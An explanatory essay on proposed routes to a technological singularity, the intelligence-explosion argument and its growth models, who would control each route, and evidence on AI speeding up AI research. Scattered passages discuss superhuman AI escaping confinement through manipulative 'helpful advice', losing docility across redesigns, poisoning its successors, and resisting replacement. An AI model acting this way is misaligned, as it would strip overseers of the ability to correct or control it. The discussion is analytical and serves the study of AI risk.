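# Proposed routes to a technological singularity and who is assumed to control each

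## What is a technological singularity, and what would it mean to control one?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to predict or control, usually because something more intelligent than people is driving the change. Most versions involve a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Writers disagree about whether, how and how soon such a period could begin. They also make very different assumptions, often without arguing for them, about who would be in charge during it.

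### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the technological singularity usually start with a second-hand remark in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in Ulam's words and doesn't mention machines smarter than people. It comes straight after a separate worry of von Neumann's, that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

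In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow as machines took over all the problems of science and technology. Later writers call the process recursive self-improvement and the resulting surge an intelligence explosion. Whether the explosion ended in utopia or extermination would depend on the machines, so Good wrote that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

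Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word to Good's idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as the first attempt in print. Vinge (1993) gave the full statement a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, telling a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He expected to be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, about four years of that window remain. Vinge reasoned by analogy with animals, which mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster than people do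 would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals.

Vinge named four routes to that point:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

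Later writers added whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as software. Vinge grouped the networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Vinge had also hoped they would be safer, but became unsure. One early reader of the paper pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

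The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word and shifted its meaning towards speed. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would hold around 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000 and each later decade doubles the one before: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. In Kurzweil's account, the rates stay finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced themselves. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) calls the word a metaphor, keeps the date at around 2045, and uses the term for the merger of people with AI. Kurzweil expects people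 to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, which would make the barrier to understanding that Vinge described temporary.

### Three meanings, and why they conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated three schools of thought about the singularity in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), because the word had come to cover so many ideas. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

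*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, which would let forecasters predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

Vinge argues that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. This view is called the *event horizon*. In its strong version, that future is wholly unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person must play at Deep Blue's level.

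Good proposed the *intelligence explosion*, and Yudkowsky also holds this view. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop becomes a runaway process and produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims do not. Yudkowsky showed this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles on a regular schedule. Suppose a forecaster extends that curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim because it predicts a world that superhuman minds will have shaped. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because minds working at the speed of transistors would push progress off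 the old curve long before 2099.

What control could mean depends on which of these a writer has in mind. If the smooth curves hold, governments can prepare for a predicted date. In an explosion, people would have little time, because they would have to find errors before the next round of improvement. If the strong event horizon is right, nobody can check a plan for what comes afterwards, so people can only work on how it begins. Vinge came close to that last position. He held that people could not prevent the singularity but did have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push can start an avalanche, though it may not be clear which push is the right one. Proposals for control are about how the period starts, how fast people let it approach, or who steers when ordinary people no longer can. This mostly answers the obvious objection that nobody can control something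 defined by its escape from control.

### Survival, autonomy and alignment

Existential risk has a fairly settled definition. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies the term to anything that threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction", or with a drastic and lasting loss of its chances of developing well. The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe.

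Bostrom distinguishes four ways humanity could fail. It may die out early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, which is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It may reach maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects later. By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life in general, not *Homo sapiens* in particular. It need not be a catastrophe if people changed themselves so much that biologists would call them a new species, but permanently ruling out any such change might be one. This definition makes human enhancement look better, and a permanent halt to technology look worse, than they would to someone who cares about the biological species as such.

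Human autonomy is a separate matter. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) defines it as the ability to set the course of one's own life, acting from one's own motives and free of outside control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the counterpart for societies as people's practical ability to use their institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This does not require people to supervise every action.

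Humanity could survive and still lose this. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint of its own, next to extinction and irreversible collapse, because people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing all influence over where civilization goes. Their bookkeeping makes the point compactly. Let E be an existential outcome and C a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI. Then

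P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The second term covers futures in which people lose their say without a disaster of that kind. A plan that only prevents such disasters would not address those futures.

Humans could lose control even if AI were not hostile. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without a single breakthrough in AI or a deliberate act by an AI system, because individuals and institutions follow their local incentives. Krook imagines an AI that acts in everyone's best interests and compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a legal guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot manage their own affairs. The AI would choose people's jobs, partners and dinners better than they could, so they would have to either accept its choices or overrule it and do worse.

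On most readings, alignment has succeeded in that story. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend, and Krook says explicitly that the problem lies elsewhere. Whether the outcome counts as "existential" is open to dispute. Krook concludes that it does by assuming that no reward could make up for lost autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter test, under which the loss must be extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential and people must have no realistic way to reverse it. They concede that applying this test still requires a judgment about which kinds of influence matter. Their test is more useful because people often hand over decisions and later take them back.

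Free people in independent states could make all their own decisions and still drive themselves to extinction by racing one another.

### Four questions and three forms of control

Every proposed route includes a control assumption, which covers who steers the transition, what they control, what means they use, and what must stay true for those means to keep working.

Vinge quotes a claim from Good's 1965 paper that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then control a machine that far surpasses them by following its own advice. This works only if the machine remains docile, which is in doubt. Vinge did not expect it to, and thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

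The fourth question concerns the society around the machine. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that writers on gradual decline describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the mere expectation of a technological singularity, just as depositors who believe a bank is failing can make it fail. The historical parallels are loose, as Jedlička admits, and they don't establish how likely such a break is. They do show a weakness in any plan that relies on a government or company calmly managing the approach to a technological singularity, because panic and political conflict could come first.

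**Gradual and mediated control** means steering the transition in stages, through human review, institutions and AI systems that supervise other AI. People test one generation of AI before they allow the next, use AI to check work that is too fast or too large for them to check themselves, and keep the legal power to stop. Vinge reports an early, related suggestion by Eric Drexler that people could constrain superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement hopeless, and compared the machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Such a prisoner would have some 2,700 years of thinking time in each of the jailers' days, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape.

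**Direct control** means that one person, company, state or AI system fixes the course of the transition, by command or by design. Taken to its limit, command produces a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that no rival can overrule. Design means settling an AI's aims or rules before it becomes powerful, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Vinge called the Asimov dream wonderful but doubted that it would last, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competitors would build the more dangerous kind.

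**Unconstrained acceleration** means developing technology as fast as possible with no one appointed to steer or restrain it. Some people recommend this, and others only think it unavoidable. Vinge argued in 1993 that it was unavoidable because the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His prediction about competition doesn't imply a good result, and he also listed human extinction among the possibilities, so anyone who recommends acceleration needs a further reason to expect it to go well.

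These three headings organize the literature, but most of the writers involved do not use them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) instead sorts expert opinion by expected outcome. The "dominance" doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will overpower the rest, the "extinction" doctrine that humanity will lose control of it, and the "replacement" doctrine that AI will take over much human work without overturning civilization. Believers in dominance and in extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep it under control, which is a good reason to sort by control.

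Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and so do categories based on control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom they quote, wants the United States to win the race decisively and then offer its rivals a deal on non-proliferation and safety norms, which is direct control followed by something more like shared institutions. A worldwide pause also fits more than one category, because somebody must have the authority to enforce it and its usual purpose is to allow time for review.

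| Route | Assumed controller | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds better AI, with review at every stage | People, institutions and supervising AI systems | Reviewers can find and reverse mistakes before the next stage arrives |
| AI builds better AI under one leader | A person, company or state, or an AI system as singleton | The leader keeps hold of its own AI and uses its power well |
| AI improves itself under aims fixed in advance | The designers, through those aims | The aims are right and survive every redesign |
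| Networks of people and computers | The users collectively | The users still shape what the network does |
| Interfaces, biological enhancement or whole brain emulation | Enhanced or uploaded people | They keep pace with AI and still care about everyone else |
| Open race | Nobody | Competition and adaptation lead somewhere good unaided |
| Delay until the transition is safe | Governments acting together | No capable developer breaks ranks |

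## How could AI that builds better AI set off an intelligence explosion?

Good proposed in a few sentences that AI could take over its own improvement, and there is now an economic model of the idea. Better AI adds to the effort that goes into improving AI, but further improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In either version, progress speeds up if the added effort outweighs the added difficulty and slows down if it doesn't, even when AI does all the work.

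### Good's argument

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a much more expensive one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

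The 1965 version drops the engineering and argues from a definition:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 needs another premise, because a machine that designs better than humans can't necessarily design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied that premise in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so if it can design a better machine than any person can, it can design one better than itself.

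The main gap in the argument is between steps 3 and 4, where Good asserted that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Machines could keep improving without an explosion if each gain were smaller than the last or took longer to achieve. The argument also depends on someone building the first machine. Good thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century, a forecast Vinge quoted in 1993.

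### The premise that carries the weight

Chalmers rebuilt the argument with three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define these terms. The paper does define them. It then argues as follows:

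1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows for a rather slow explosion. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", and the defeaters he has in mind are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

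Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people create AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve that method to produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the algorithm and extend the training.

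The third premise adds to Good's argument the condition that each system must create a successor that surpasses it by at least a fixed margin. This condition rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes the thesis as the "most crucial assumption" and suggests that opponents would do best to attack it.

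AI that keeps building better AI won't set off an intelligence explosion if the gains shrink too quickly. In an example from Chalmers, one generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. If each generation instead gains 10%, a hundred generations multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times. Chalmers's argument requires sustained growth in only one type of system, not in every possible mind, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

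Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. That link can fail for some abilities. He finds it more plausible that an explosion in design ability would increase scientific ability than the capacity for happiness, and he has similar doubts about wisdom.

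### A model of the feedback loop

The proportionality thesis becomes testable once somebody writes it as an equation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the research effort. Then

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

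The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The exponent λ is the return to research effort at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. λ can be below 1 because, for instance, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises, and θ sets the overall scale.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this, and folding the constant into θ, gives

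dA/dt = θ · A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore a growth rate of θ · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises along with A, so growth speeds itself up. If they are equal, A drops out and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. The software still improves without limit in that case, but ever more slowly. Researchers often state the same test as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1.

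Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and λ − β = 0.2, the factor is about 0.87 and the doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.1 months and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 12 / (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months, so A becomes infinite in the model by then. If λ − β = −0.2, the factor is about 1.15 and the doublings take 12, 13.8, 15.8 months and so on.

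| Months until A has grown | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| 1,024-fold | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| 32,768-fold | 81 | 180 | 565 |

An observer could barely tell the three cases apart for the first two years. Compared with the middle case, the second doubling comes less than two months earlier in one and less than two months later in the other, a difference well within the noise of most measures of AI progress.

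### Why nothing real reaches infinity

The 93-month figure need not be taken literally. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such models break down in the limit, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

Ord's more specific criticism, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that the equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Real AI improves in steps, because each system has to be designed and trained before it can work on the next one. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, and the model can't reach infinity in that period however large each improvement is.

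Progress becomes infinite in a finite time only if the time each generation of AI takes to build the next shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an old example by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, machine researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months and three months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. The time needed to build chip factories and train models doesn't shrink like that. Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, as AI takes over the research, then exponential at a new rate set by the speed of machines, and finally to level off. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be very fast, but it isn't evidence of a coming singularity in the mathematical sense.

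This also addresses the common objection that every apparent exponential turns out to be an S-curve. Ord agrees that this one would too, but its importance depends on how high it levels off. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits of intelligence. If he is right, AI could far surpass people before the curve levels off. But it could also level off below the physical limits. Ord lists several lower limits, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and adds that an explosion might stall even earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it.

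### Software, chips and factories

The discussion so far has assumed that computing power stays fixed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) relax that assumption and describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other code. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which leads to better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, which leads to more chips. They expect AI to automate the loops in that order, because software work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on how they do it.

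Their estimates of room for growth are in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. They call the figures very rough.

| Loop | Longest delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth before physical limits | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
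| Chip technology | Many months to produce the new chips | 65% | A millionfold | Chip designers and equipment makers as well |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth | Mining, construction and energy companies as well |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the production loop, this is because if robots can build robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many more. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three. If the software loop fizzled out, an explosion could still happen, but it would be slower. Davidson and colleagues also think the classic picture of a jump to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because models take so long to train.

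The loops differ greatly in who could control them. A leading AI company already has everything it needs for an explosion in software alone, so a single country or even a single company could pull far ahead. Once better chips are necessary, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also have influence, because their companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. An explosion that depends on factories needs much of the world's industry. Davidson and colleagues think it would spread power most widely, though it may also favour authoritarian states that can build quickly.

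### Growth eras without a self-improving machine

The economist Robin Hanson describes a route to explosive growth that does not centre on a self-improving system. He divides human history into eras of roughly steady growth. The human economy doubled about every 225,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with the move to farming and about 60 with the move to industry. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests the cause could be machines, including emulated brains, that can do nearly all human work and that companies can copy as fast as they can build the hardware.

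Two past transitions are very thin evidence for the size of a third, but the mechanism has better support. In standard growth models, an economy can reinvest its output in more machines but not in more workers, so the supply of workers limits growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that AI would remove this limit if it could flexibly replace human labour, because output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output and more ideas. Ord describes a precedent from the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

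The speed-up in this kind of explosion is the combined effect of millions of firms replacing workers because it is profitable. No laboratory or machine directs it, so a regulator that watched only the leading AI companies would miss most of the decisions that cause it.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, objected in 2011 that science runs into a "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make further progress. Kurzweil replied that the genome contains too little information for the brain's basic design to be so complicated. His reply answers Allen's objection about the brain but not about research in general, where the evidence supports Allen. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have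 all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

In the growth model, a complexity brake is a large β, and its effect depends on how β compares with λ. People who expect an explosion can accept that the brake exists and argue that the AI workforce could be large enough to overcome it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers, if an expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. They also estimate that if efficiency kept improving at its present rate after full automation, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

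Whether this is enough depends on r, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI trusts its chess estimate most, because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish record how much each update improves its play and how many tests they ran to find it. That estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be 1. Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields, including computer vision and linear programming, are above 1, but each depends on a single average growth rate. Its estimate for the American economy as a whole is about 0.25. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put r above 1.

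Chan and colleagues use more recent central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, from three subfields of AI. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

That projection may be an upper-end case. The 90% ranges for two of the three subfields extend well below 1. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Jones's theory normally keeps λ at or below 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last, so the acceleration is gentler. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train an AI system, while the model of the feedback loop depends on how efficiently they can run one. Some omissions,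 however, make the estimates too low. For example, most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. In March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thought the most likely result was three years of progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one was possible.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these difficulties to argue against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. He argues that ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold up whole processes, and progress faces physical limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in tasks such as chess. In his view, a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs far stronger evidence than Good or Chalmers offered.

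The argument from linear gains is weaker than it looks, because the same gains can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a player's rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Chalmers shows what would follow from proportionality but gives little reason to expect it. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether an explosion would happen or justify confidence that one is impossible.

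### Bottlenecks

Most of the estimates above measure research effort by counting researchers and leave out the computing power AI researchers need to run experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers may have to queue for them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), also the source of the figures of 1.2 to 1.9, considers a case in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for the rest. Doubling labour alone would then raise total research input by only about 26%. Effective returns would fall by a factor of three, to below 1, and the software explosion would not happen.

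More efficient software does not remove the problem by itself. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but it also lets developers make the next frontier model proportionally larger, and experiments may have to grow with that model to be informative. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments have to grow, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. They reply that researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and that AI might get better at this. Nobody outside the companies has the data to decide between these positions. The possible need for larger experiments is probably the most serious technical objection, but it applies much less to an explosion in which AI also produces chips.

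A related objection comes from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months, of which nine go on research and three on the training run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the generation takes 3.9 months, about three times as fast as before. At a hundred times, it takes 3.09 months. Even infinitely fast research leaves the three months of training, so the overall speed-up can never exceed four.

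Amdahl's law holds exactly, but only while the slow part stays the same. Developers can improve an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the three months. Chan and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. They admit that there is no direct evidence on how far any of this can go. Some of the delay may also be deliberate. If people spend a month reviewing each new system before using it, that month takes up a growing share of the total time as everything else speeds up, which makes skipping the review more tempting.

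Most of these models leave out social forces such as regulation and conflict. Jedlička criticises Ishizaki and Sugiyama's 2025 model, in which AI reaches a singularity through recursive self-improvement, for assuming "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Davidson and colleagues likewise set aside regulation and conflict when they give their percentages, and Chalmers puts such things under "defeaters". This is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but the results describe what AI development could do if nobody interfered, so they are not forecasts.

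### The condition in Good's last sentence

Good's 1965 argument included the proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Chalmers and Davidson and colleagues both quote the passage without the proviso. The omission is understandable, since the explosion doesn't require the machine to be docile, but human control does.

In 1962 Good imagined a more political form of control, in which a single machine would be under the United Nations. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines might meet at a summit conference and would then presumably decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government. On that route, the machines would make the crucial decision rather than the United Nations.

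The later proviso covers only the first machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Docility would have to survive every redesign, even though people might not understand the methods used. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving it, independently of the others, its chance of lasting through a hundred generations would be about 37%. Real failures would not be independent. A docile machine might catch faults in its successor, and a machine that had lost its docility might prevent its successors from regaining it. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones.

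The proportionality thesis links intelligence to skill at designing intelligent machines, but not to skill at keeping them docile. That second link would need its own evidence. People must also receive the machine's advice while they can still use it. In the example with λ − β = 0.2, they have 12 months to understand and apply the advice during the first doubling, and three months during the eleventh.

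## Has AI-driven acceleration begun?

AI has begun to speed up AI research in at least one leading company, but people there still decide what to work on. The feedback loop described earlier closes only when AI supplies the research effort itself. A company could double its pace with better tools and still be far from that. Most of the public evidence comes from two documents. The first is *When AI builds itself*, an essay published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The second is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models.

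### Anthropic's own figures

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code on its own. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

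Two other tests come closer to research. In one, Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't carry over to real training runs. Comparing the models is still informative because they all had the same task.

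The second test concerns judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

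Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong decision, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every moment in research were one of these two kinds, these figures imply that Claude would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The test shows that Claude is getting better at spotting a better option when a researcher has made a poor decision, but not that its judgment is better than a researcher's overall.

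Anthropic similarly says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals and recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. That is a good reason to be cautious about the headline numbers, though the most damaging qualification, the 20% result, comes from a footnote in Anthropic's own essay.

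### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out how much of an overstatement it is. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and AI helps with nothing else. If M is the rise in code output and β the share of time once spent coding, a standard economic model gives a researcher speed-up of

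U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The answer is far below eight because the other half of the job still runs at its old speed. The answer hardly changes if coding and other research work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other than in the model.

Faster researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, speeding up researchers by a factor of 2.8 raises the overall pace by a factor of about 1.8. Doubling the pace would require speeding them up by a factor of about 3.5.

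AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. The table applies the same two steps to that case and to a poll of Anthropic's staff.

| Starting figure | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research overall |
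|---|---|---|
| 8 times the code, all as useful as before | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 times the code, with 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Staff estimate of 4 times the output, at face value | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Kwa's best guess is that AI makes researchers about 2.5 times as fast. The true figure could be lower if they now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, or if they spend more time coding because it has become more fun. It could be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding.

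The last row comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Taken literally, this would mean AI had more than doubled the company's research progress. But in April, Anthropic wrote in the model's documentation that AI had brought progress "well short of" a sustained doubling. If the literal claim were true, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who, without AI, could do four hours of everything, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely.

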